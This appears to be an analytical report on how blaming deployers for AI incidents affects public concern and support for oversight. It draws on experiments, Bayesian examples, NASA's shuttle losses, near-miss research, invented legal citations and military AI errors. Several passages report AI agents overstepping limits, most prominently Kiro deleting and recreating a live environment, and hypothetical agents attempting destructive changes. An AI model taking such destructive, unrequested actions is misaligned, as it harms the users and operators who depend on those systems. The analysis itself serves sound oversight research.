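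This fits the reassurance claim only loosely, because the participants who read about a brand never judged another algorithm and didn't think an algorithm was involved. It also fits poorly with the oversight claim, which depends on people suspecting other deployers once one has been careless. A rating of 4.21 is close to the middle of the scale, and without a group that read about no failure, it is impossible to tell whether suspicion of other organisations rose.

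Some evidence suggests that the perceived cause of a failure matters little. Participants in Study 2 rated whether the reasons for a decision lay inside or outside the algorithm or person that made it. They rated the algorithm's reasons as more internal than the person's, but this did not explain why they generalised from the algorithm's decision. If where people locate the cause has no effect, attributing a failure to the deployer rather than the model should have little effect either. But the measure came from research on human motivation and suited this question poorly. Participants judged, for example, whether the algorithm had carried out its task from intrinsic or extrinsic motivation, which reveals little about why a calculation went wrong.

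*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment on trust after a failure by a human expert, a technician, who had help from an AI system. Among the 219 participants who judged an AI-assisted expert, failure lowered trust in the expert on all three measures. It had no statistically significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team. As the second premise of the reassurance claim predicts, participants treated the failure as information about the human. But the failure did not raise trust in the AI, and a sample of this size could miss a modest loss of trust. The experiment also measured trust only in the AI that the expert had used, not in other AI systems.

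### What happens to the company's reputation

People may judge the company that used an algorithm quite differently from how they judge other algorithms. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which people generally reacted less badly to a brand when an algorithm, rather than employees, had made the mistake. In one, participants read that Fiat Chrysler was recalling 4.8 million vehicles because of a cruise control defect. They rated the brand 4.59 out of 7 if an algorithm had caused the defect and 4.17 if employees had. They reacted less badly to the algorithm's mistake partly because they thought it less capable than employees of intending and acting, and so held it less responsible.

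This is compatible with Longoni and colleagues' results. A driver can forgive Fiat Chrysler for an algorithm's mistake and still expect other companies' algorithms to make mistakes.

These results suggest that a company protecting its brand should blame the algorithm, but AWS blamed the user. One likely reason is that Amazon sells the algorithm. Another is that blaming Kiro might not have helped. In Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, the advantage of blaming the algorithm disappeared when the faulty investment program was called "Charles", when the algorithm learned from data, and when customers interacted with it. The advantage reversed when the task was subjective, such as judging university applicants' personalities. Kiro has a name, relies on machine learning and converses with its users, so people might have judged Amazon as harshly for Kiro's error as for an engineer's.

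In a further experiment, participants also read how the company would prevent future errors. The table gives their ratings of the brand.

| Cause of the defect | Company promised more human supervision | Company promised more technological supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Employees | 4.63 | 4.15 |

People preferred a remedy that addressed whoever or whatever was blamed for the failure. Amazon offered one when it blamed "user error" and introduced peer review. If the company had blamed the agent and introduced peer review, its customers might have liked it less, even though Study 5 suggests that human oversight is what makes people expect fewer errors from the next algorithm. The explanation that best protects a brand is therefore not always the one that most reduces concern about AI.

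### How much an explanation should change a belief

These experiments also don't directly compare explanations for the same AI failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, at least shows what a careful person would conclude.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous, in the sense that it is prone to destructive actions. They expect a dangerous model to cause a serious incident at a given company within a year with probability 0.5, and a safe model with probability 0.1. Then they hear that an incident has happened. The chance that the model is dangerous is now:

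(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 56%

Next they learn that the company had misconfigured its access controls. With the controls in that state, they think, even a safe model would have caused an incident with probability 0.4. The figure for a dangerous model stays at 0.5. The calculation becomes:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.10 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 24%

Statisticians call this "explaining away". When an event has two possible causes, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Here the explanation removes nearly all of the alarm the incident created, but belief in the danger still ends slightly above the 20% it started from. The incident goes from being 5 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one to 1.25 times as likely, and any ratio above 1 raises the belief.

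Whether blaming the deployer lowers concern depends on the comparison. It should leave people less worried than if they had heard about the incident with no explanation, but not normally less worried than they were before the incident. A survey that compared two groups of readers after an incident could find strong support for the claim that blaming the deployer reassures people, even if both groups had become more worried.

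There are exceptions. Deployers may give broad permissions mainly to models that have behaved well in the past, which would make the permissions weak evidence that the model is safe. If 60% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones had broad permissions, the final figure would be 17%, a little below the starting point. An examination of the model that found nothing wrong could have the same effect, but a company that only announces a misconfiguration has not reported one.

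The news about access controls should also change what people think of deployers. Suppose the same person starts with a 30% belief that deployers in general are careless, and expects a misconfiguration of this kind with probability 0.4 if they are and 0.1 if they are not. After learning of the misconfiguration, the belief becomes:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 63%

The two beliefs can be combined into a forecast for a different company that uses the same model, given the chance that a safe model causes an incident when the controls are sound. A chance of about 0.03 is consistent with the other numbers, because a safe model's average across well-run and badly run deployments is then 0.1. A dangerous model causes an incident with probability 0.5 regardless of the controls.

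| What the person knows | Chance the model is dangerous | Chance deployers are careless | Chance of an incident at another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 30% | 18% |
| An incident happened | 56% | 40% | 33% |
| An incident happened and the controls were misconfigured | 24% | 63% | 22% |

The last column measures signal value. The unexplained incident raises the forecast for the other company by about 15 percentage points, and the explained incident raises it by about 4. About two-thirds of the 4-point rise comes from new doubts about deployers. So a careful person who fully accepts the company's explanation should still expect slightly more trouble elsewhere than before.

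### When reassurance is justified

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 0.4 chance that a safe model would have caused the incident under the same conditions. That chance should sometimes be higher. If an engineer tells a clean-up program to empty the wrong folder, any program that works properly will delete the files, so the accident is no evidence against it. But if a safe model would rarely have caused the incident even with the controls misconfigured, the chance stays near 0.1 and the probability that the model is dangerous stays near 56%.

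Broad permissions explain why a destructive action succeeded but not why the agent tried it. Someone who knows only that Cost Explorer went down learns a lot from hearing about the access controls, but much less if they have also read that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment. They still don't know how often a sound agent would make that choice. Engineers sometimes rebuild a system from scratch, and an agent that couldn't have known customers were using this one might reasonably do the same. In that case the reassurance would be justified, but because of what the agent knew rather than the permissions it had.

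Reassurance is riskiest when many deployers use the same model. If 1,000 companies each give an agent 1,000 tasks, and the agent attempts a destructive change in one task out of 10,000, it will make 100 attempts. If 900 of the companies have reviews that catch 95% of attempts, and the other 100 have no review, we would expect 14 or 15 outages. Ten of them would be at the companies without a review, and each of those companies could truthfully blame its own controls. Yet halving the agent's rate of destructive attempts would halve the number of outages, both at companies with reviews and at those without.

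Someone who accepted each of those explanations separately, and each time concluded that the model wasn't at fault, would miss this. They also probably wouldn't hear about the roughly 85 attempts that reviewers caught, which are better evidence about the model because no misconfiguration explains them.

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people may generalise too much from one AI system to others, because US government agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. That argument is weaker if the contractors all build on the same model, since people who treat those products as alike will be roughly right. People often can't tell whether products share a model, because companies do not always name the one they use.

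If people see AI systems as alike and blame all of them for one system's failure, they might also clear all of them when a company announces that one system was not at fault. The third premise of the reassurance claim depends on something like this, but the experiments on generalising tested only failures and misconduct. Even if people do reason this way, they would be mistaken, because showing that one agent was sound provides very little evidence about agents built on other models.

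People may also trust other deployers too much. The 22% forecast in the table assumes that learning of one careless deployer makes people more suspicious of deployers in general. But Longoni and colleagues' participants saw people as more varied than algorithms and generalised less from a brand's failure than from an algorithm's. If readers of the Kiro story conclude only that AWS was careless, their forecast for other companies falls from 22% to just under 20%. They would then worry too little about AI incidents elsewhere, even if they had judged the model correctly.

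## How repeated failures come to seem normal

A careful person who accepts a company's explanation of one incident should end up slightly more worried than before. But AI incidents recur, and people may react differently to the twentieth than to the first. Three separate processes could make failure seem normal. Desensitization affects the public, who react less to each new incident after seeing similar ones. Normalization of deviance happens inside organisations, when staff accept departures from their own safety standards because nothing bad has followed. A single lucky escape can also persuade people that they were never in much danger.

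These processes can occur separately. Engineers can accept more and more risk while the public is alarmed, or take a danger seriously after the public has lost interest in it. Blaming the deployer may also affect each process differently.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts on 28 January 1986. O-rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had failed. A presidential commission found that NASA had kept flying despite repeated O-ring damage, and the public concluded that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan studied the original records and disputed that conclusion in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997). She found that the managers had followed every launch rule, and that the engineers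 who protested on the eve of the launch had spent years recommending that the shuttle fly.

The process went roughly as follows:

1. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design had not predicted, and treated it as a sign of danger.
2. They analysed the damage and found a reason to tolerate it, mainly that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed.
3. They formally classed the damage as an acceptable risk.
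4. The shuttle flew and came back safely.
5. The damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight.

The design allowed for no damage. But engineers compared each flight with what they had accepted last time, so the amount of damage they accepted could grow greatly without anyone deciding on a large increase. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one because it set the precedent for the rest.

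The evidence looked much less clear at the time than it did afterwards. In one case, engineers traced damage to a piece of lint on an O-ring. They fixed such problems, and the clean flights that followed convinced them the joint was safe. The worst damage up to that point came in January 1985, after three nights of about −7 °C, but nobody had proof that cold was the cause or expected such weather again. By the middle of that year, O-rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had predicted the erosion, so they took it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

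Blaming the lint is the closest parallel to blaming a deployer. The lint was a real cause and could be fixed, but engineers learned little from it about whether the joint design was sound. A company that traces an agent's destructive action to one misconfigured role, corrects the role and then has a few months without incident could be falsely reassured in the same way. Human review could also serve as a backup, as the second O-ring did. If reviewers stop 19 out of 20 destructive attempts, staff may come to see the attempts as routine and each catch as proof that the system works.

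Blaming the deployer can also interrupt normalization, because it identifies the weak safeguard as a departure from good practice. AWS, for example, added a peer-review rule instead of accepting the risk. Normalization would look more like a company formally deciding, after several outages, that losses of this size are acceptable in return for using agents.

How far up the organisation the blame goes also matters. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam debris struck it. Engineers had seen foam strikes for years and classed them as acceptable, and a few days after the accident the programme manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the Challenger commission put most of the responsibility on individual managers. NASA reassigned some of those managers and others retired early, but the political and budget pressures on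 the agency remained.

NASA's history doesn't isolate the effect of investigators blaming individuals, because NASA also rewrote procedures and built systems for tracking faults, and later decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the improvements. But it suggests that "the engineer had the wrong permissions" is a worse lesson for a deployer than "we pushed staff to use agents before our controls were ready", even if both are true.

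### What people learn from near misses

Normalization of deviance develops over many decisions, but people can also draw a false lesson from a single near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, although luck was the difference between the near miss and the failure.

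In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A survey that measures only how likely people think an AI accident is could therefore miss this complacency.

The same researchers found the effect with hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes a study they ran with Matthew Cronin, in which about 100 people decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new home. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the previous year, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew about near misses were less inclined to protect themselves.

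The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared near misses seen as disasters that "did not occur" with those seen as disasters that "almost happened". The scenarios involved evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared among people with different levels of expertise.

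In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls reassuring near misses "resilient" and worrying ones "vulnerable." The distinction depends largely on how people interpret the event. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, they can conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky.

Treating a near miss as harmless reduces caution more than treating it as a lucky escape increases it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later hurricane experiment in which people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard about no near miss or about one with obvious bad effects. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, summarises the research by saying that stressing vulnerability only brings people back to about the level of precaution they would have had without a near miss. If that is right, an honest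 account of a lucky escape prevents false comfort but does little to create new concern.

### When reassurance from a near miss is reasonable

Most of this research used hypothetical choices, but Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) used real money in *Near-losses in insurance markets*. Their 160 participants played a game with a wheel of 18 fields, one of which cost the player 18 units of experimental currency. Participants could buy or sell insurance before each spin. A near loss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one.

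Near losses did not significantly change how much participants privately said the insurance was worth to them. When participants traded with each other, buyers' bids, which averaged 2.22 units, were about 0.26 units higher after a near loss. This small move towards caution is the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley found. But everyone could see that the chance of losing was 1 in 18, so a near loss gave them no new information about the risk. The odds of an AI accident are unknown, so a near miss is much more open to interpretation.

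Sandman argues that people can be rational to feel reassured by close calls when they do not know how often such events lead to accidents. A safety engineer who knows that one in 50 close calls ends in an accident will see a rise in close calls as a warning, but someone who does not know the ratio will see each harmless close call as evidence that accidents are rare.

Suppose this second person begins by treating every possible ratio, from none to all, as equally likely. The standard result is that after *n* close calls without an accident, the next one has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of causing an accident. That chance is about 8% after 10 close calls and 1% after 100. But if all *n* happened in one year and close calls continue at the same rate, the expected number of accidents next year is *n* ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 0.83 after a year with 10 and 0.98 after a year with 100. A person who remembers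 only that the last hundred were harmless will miss that the expected number of accidents is slightly higher, even though each close call is less likely to cause one.

### Which lesson blaming the deployer teaches

No experiment described here tested whether blaming the deployer makes an incident look like a narrow escape or a success. The Kiro outage did some harm, but it was also a near miss, because an agent with the same permissions could have deleted something more important than a cost tracker. A company that says "our access controls were misconfigured" is admitting that a safeguard was missing, which should suggest that luck limited the damage. The senior AWS employee who called the outages foreseeable seems to have seen them as near misses.

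Companies usually announce the fix along with the fault, which can make the news reassuring. Readers who learn that the service is back, the permissions are correct and peer review is now compulsory may remember that the system coped. The explanation also mentions luck only in connection with what the deployer did. It gives readers no reason to think that the agent's choice could easily have led to something worse, so they could become more cautious about permissions but less worried about models.

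Blaming the deployer may nevertheless help organisations learn. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines between 1990 and 2007 learned from near misses if the type of near miss was recognised and known to have caused accidents before, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Excessive permissions meet both conditions. An agent choosing deletion as a solution is newer, and companies may have no category for it, so they might learn more slowly from the model's part in an incident than from the deployer's.

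### Explaining incidents away one at a time

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, believes that people will miss the warnings altogether. Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, discusses Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. The argument has four steps:

1. A warning shot, by definition, does no serious damage.
2. The system that produces it will therefore tend to look incompetent, and its behaviour will look like a bug that the company can easily fix.
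3. The company fixes the visible behaviour without solving the underlying problem, and people get used to the remaining oddities or find them funny.
4. People then count all the harmless incidents as evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people who say they will worry once they see one have not said what would persuade them. The same objection applies to the hope that gradual progress will provide plenty of warning.

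In Gwern's example, everyone could see that the threats came from the chatbot, and people still dismissed them. Warnings can therefore lose their effect without anyone blaming a deployer, though blaming one gives people another way to dismiss them. It may also be more persuasive, because a misconfigured permission is a real fault, while "the chatbot was being silly" is barely an explanation.

The argument is strongest when applied to a series of incidents. In the earlier worked example, one explained incident was 1.25 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, which barely raised a 20% belief that the model was dangerous. But if ten separate companies with misconfigured controls report incidents with the same model, those incidents together are about 9.3 times as likely (1.25 to the tenth power) with a dangerous model. Belief in the danger should then rise to about 70%, but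 a person who completely dismisses each incident stays at 20%.

That calculation has a serious gap because it ignores the companies where nothing happened. In the same example, a badly configured deployment is 0.83 times as likely to get through the year without an incident if the model is dangerous as it is if the model is safe. Twelve such incident-free deployments would almost exactly cancel the evidence from the ten incidents. Sandman makes a related point that investigators look for near misses after an accident but rarely count the near misses that led to nothing. Gwern is right that explained incidents should add up as evidence, but nobody can tell what they add up to without knowing how many deployments there were.

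### When a harm becomes endemic

Reports of AI incidents can rise because the systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because journalists have become more interested. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they have case counts but do not know how many people were exposed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows their methods. It proposes adjusting the counts for use, media attention and delays in reporting, and then having experts judge which of six phases a type of harm has reached.

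| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls are missing |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high rate, and attempts to reduce them have largely failed |
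| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, though some risk remains |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a control stops working. Abraham and colleagues tried the method on self-driving cars and on fraud using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). For self-driving cars, they could check their results against California's compulsory crash reports and mileage records. They concluded that statistical models could not determine a harm's phase on their own, so they want expert panels to do it. They also warn that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, so it misses many minor events and gives too much weight to famous ones.

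"Endemic and unmitigated" is the phase closest to failure becoming normal, but it describes how often a harm occurs, not how people feel about it. People can still be furious about an endemic harm. Blaming deployers could affect the frequency of harm and public anger separately. It might calm people without changing the rate of incidents, or lead to better safeguards while people remain just as angry.

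The phases also help show whether blaming deployers works as a remedy. If lax supervision is the main cause of a harm, punishing deployers for it and requiring better checks should eventually move the harm into a mitigated phase. If the rate of harm stays high for years, either the checks are not happening or the underlying fault is too common for checks to contain.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

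The longest public series of this kind comes from the courts. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. A famous early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, in which a lawyer had relied on ChatGPT. Courts treat the failure as the lawyer's because lawyers are responsible for what they file. In this report's terms, the lawyer is a user, and a law firm that provides the tool is a deployer.

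The programmer Simon Willison had expected the *Mata* story to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but lawyers kept making it. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which records court decisions on such filings, the tool used and any penalty. In May 2025 it held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month (Willison, 2025). By the end of the year, the total was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A June 2026 note, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gives 1,545, and Vaquill AI (2026) found 2,184 in October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

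| Date of count | Cases in the database | Cases added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The daily figures suggest that growth levelled off in mid-2026 at about five new cases a day. That would be consistent with an endemic harm, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the harm has reached that phase. Charlotin may add cases long after courts decide them, courts may have become better at spotting fabrications, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If that number doubled while daily cases held steady, the rate per filing fell by about half.

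Blame has at least led to rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a 2026 change to Florida's court rules requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited". The rule improves checking but doesn't change the models. *Handling Hallucinations* also cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools produced hallucinations at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up real documents before answering. At those rates, a small lapse in checking is enough to put an invented case before a judge.

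Courts are still paying attention to invented citations, although these are no longer new. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that judges were complaining about the time the citations took away from the merits of cases. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has since mentioned Charlotin in its own writing. This is poor evidence that people become desensitized, at least when they have to deal with the failures. But judges must respond to each filing, while newspaper readers can stop reading, so judges' reactions may not be a good guide to the public's.

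There are some signs that the legal profession is adapting to repeated AI failures. The UNC Law Library article describes how legal databases have chosen to represent citations to nonexistent cases, a question that hardly arose before 2023. Lawyers also keep using the tools. Willison's impression is that more of them return to AI despite the cautionary stories because legal research takes so much time. Some may read about a sanctioned colleague and conclude that only careless lawyers have this problem, which would fit the reassurance claim. But growing use of AI and time pressure could explain the same behaviour.

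### What opinion polls can show

If people were becoming desensitized, one might expect general concern about AI to fall as incidents accumulated. In the United States, Pew Research Center polling found that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was then almost flat, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University asked a different question and found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024.

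All these figures predate the Kiro outage, so they cover a period when the public knew AI mainly through chatbots. The Pew series shows no collapse in concern, though the Gallup result shows that some kinds of concern can fall. Neither shows whether incidents affected concern. People who start using AI at work may come to think better of it regardless of what they read about accidents elsewhere.

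A steady level of concern doesn't rule out desensitization either, because these polls measure how worried people are at one moment, not how they react to each new incident. If the first few incidents worried people and the next hundred added nothing, the polls would still show steady concern. To detect desensitization, pollsters would have to question people shortly before and after many comparable incidents and see whether the increases in concern shrank over time.

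Even that would not isolate the effect of blaming deployers. Most people hear several explanations of an incident or none, and polls seldom record which one they believed. Companies probably also blame deployers more often when the deployer was careless, so the incidents themselves would differ. Over the same years, people's views of AI also responded to new products, worries about jobs and their own use of it. The comparison suggested earlier, between people who read explanations blaming deployers and people who read explanations blaming models, could separate these influences if it covered a series of incidents over several weeks. A third group would read no explanations, and all three would then read the same account of a final incident. If blaming deployers makes failure seem normal, the group whose explanations blamed deployers should react least to that incident.

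## Whether blaming deployers builds support for overseeing deployment

The oversight claim is that blaming deployers builds support for rules on deployment. It relies on the idea that even people who have become used to a failure may demand action if they think somebody could have prevented it. There is some evidence for this in political science, because people's beliefs about the cause of a problem affect whether they expect the government to deal with it.

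### Bad luck and carelessness

The political scientist Deborah Stone developed this idea in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022). Stone sorts explanations of a harm into four types of cause, based on whether someone guided the action that caused it and whether they intended the result. A college textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, uses hurricanes to illustrate accidental causes, and companies that put profit ahead of controlling pollution to illustrate intentional ones. The AI examples in the table are new.

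| Type of cause | Action | Result | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody guided it | Unintended | A model fails in a way nobody could have foreseen |
| Mechanical | Someone acted through a machine, or through a person who behaved like one | Intended | An agent hacks a bank because its user told it to |
| Intentional | Someone guided it | Intended | A scammer clones a voice to fake a kidnapping |
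| Inadvertent | Someone guided it | Unintended | A company gives an agent broad permissions to save time, and the agent deletes a live system |

People rarely expect a government to prevent bad luck. Campaigners therefore try to show that a harm comes from something people do and could do differently. Anyone who would have to pay for the change has a reason to call the harm an accident or blame somebody else. The explanation that prevails helps determine who has to change and who gets the authority to require it.

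Stone classes machines that run amok as accidental causes. If people hear that an AI agent "went rogue", they may see it as a freak event that no rule could have prevented. "We gave the agent too much access" attributes the failure to carelessness that the deployer could have avoided, so on Stone's theory it should make people more likely to see the failure as a problem for government.

However, Stone's theory only requires that someone had control, not necessarily the deployer. "The developer trained the agent in a way that rewarded drastic fixes" also describes an inadvertent cause, and it points towards rules on training. The theory is therefore a reason to blame deployers rather than chance, but not a reason to blame deployers rather than developers.

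### Where safety measures belong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more specific reason to focus on deployment. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use a model. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and include a link. The text is the same as in an ordinary work email. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

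Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside models, in tools such as email scanners and website blocklists. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They see some value in training models to behave safely and in testing them, but think safety requires much more than that.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they believe it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements in either direction. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use, and that choosing where to put each one takes skill.

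The exceptions matter more for AI agents. A model that writes an email can't inspect the web page, but an agent working on a live system can often check what it is about to delete and who is using it. The more an agent can find out, the more reasonable it is to expect it to act on that information. Deployers still matter because they decide what the agent has access to.

The essay also gives reason to doubt that blaming deployers always suits developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think people believe safety is a property of models partly because it would be convenient. If it were, companies could check whether a model was safe enough to release, and would be liable only if its safety guarantees failed. Responsibility is much harder to limit once people look at the whole context. They argue that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial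 ones, but see no legal way to enforce this.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while expecting AI to transform society. They think models will keep improving quickly and that highly capable ones will remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, of which alignment (training models to pursue the goals people intend) is only one. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

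Support for overseeing deployment can come from concern about models as well as from confidence in them. If powerful models will be everywhere and some will misbehave, that is a reason to supervise their use more closely. This argument doesn't show how common either attitude is among the public.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly claimed that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays CNN's 18 September account that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

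Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes at length from a Guardian article about the incident by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. They acknowledged that other major outlets had not verified CNN's report. They blamed "government reliance on error-prone systems", which makes the deployer the main cause, but added that manufacturers market these systems as close to superintelligent. In Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru also argues that AI companies should be held liable under existing laws, so people can evidently blame a deployer without excusing the developer.

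Gebru and Bender complained that lawmakers had not called for regulation after the incident, though they had done so over fears of rogue AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, similarly criticised the tech world for imagining doomsdays while ignoring a real one. This looks like evidence against the claim that blaming deployers builds support for oversight, because a deployer's carelessness had nearly caused a catastrophe and the public response was weak.

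Three senior Democratic senators did respond, though. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the ship incident. They also wanted an investigation of a US strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. According to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, the senators were concerned that the Defense Department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

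The senators' reasoning closely matches the claim that blaming deployers builds support for overseeing deployment. They took two failures as evidence of a wider habit of carelessness and did not trust the department to correct it on its own. But they asked for an investigation rather than a law, and their party did not control the Senate. Meanwhile, the department kept expanding its use of AI. Within about ten days of the letter, the defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

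### When human oversight fails

Keating agrees that the way people use AI may be a bigger danger than the AI's own goals, but doubts that keeping a "human in the loop" is an adequate remedy. People tend to trust automated systems too much and to overlook problems the systems haven't flagged, which psychologists call automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source.

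Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions, despite evidence that it made errors as much as 10% of the time, so formal human approval did little to filter out the errors.

People can therefore support oversight without supporting what makes it work. Suppose reviewers can spot 95% of an agent's destructive actions when they examine them properly, but trust the agent enough to examine only one in ten. They will catch about 9.5% of those actions. A rule that requires only a human signature would be met whether or not they examined the actions. Such a rule could also make the reviewer the obvious person to blame for the next failure, as in the moral crumple zone.

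A human check did work in the ship incident, but it came late. In Gebru and Bender's account, US officials looked further into the intelligence report moments before carrying out the plan and found that it came from a chatbot. Rules on deployment could require someone to check a report's sources much earlier, before it reaches the people planning an operation.

Blaming the way people use a system can also lead to changes in the system itself. The Minab strike hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The cause was probably outdated data that people had fed into Maven, a command-and-control system made by the US company Palantir. Keating reports that Palantir responded with upgrades intended to make Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target before recommending it.

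*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) describes analysts' warnings that careless integration of AI into defence systems could lead to catastrophic mistakes. For people who hold this view, deployer failures are themselves a catastrophic risk, and overseeing deployment directly addresses that risk, even if it does little about others.

### Whether a known culprit brings accountability

People should find it easier to demand change when they know whom to blame. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) tested a version of this idea using the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents in March 2025. They looked at whether the developer and deployer of each system were known and whether the database's editors had tagged any reports as responses. The editors introduced that tag for public acknowledgements by the companies responsible, but also used it for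 reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Who was behind the system | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 incidents with responses | Approximate chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation was both developer and deployer | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Neither the developer nor the deployer was known | 9.4% | 29% | 15% |

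Incidents with no known developer or deployer were about four times as likely to have a response. Eighty percent of them involved deepfakes. In one, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised meetings, police opened an investigation, and the state committed to drafting new laws. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and two members of Congress from opposing parties reintroduced a bill against sharing such images.

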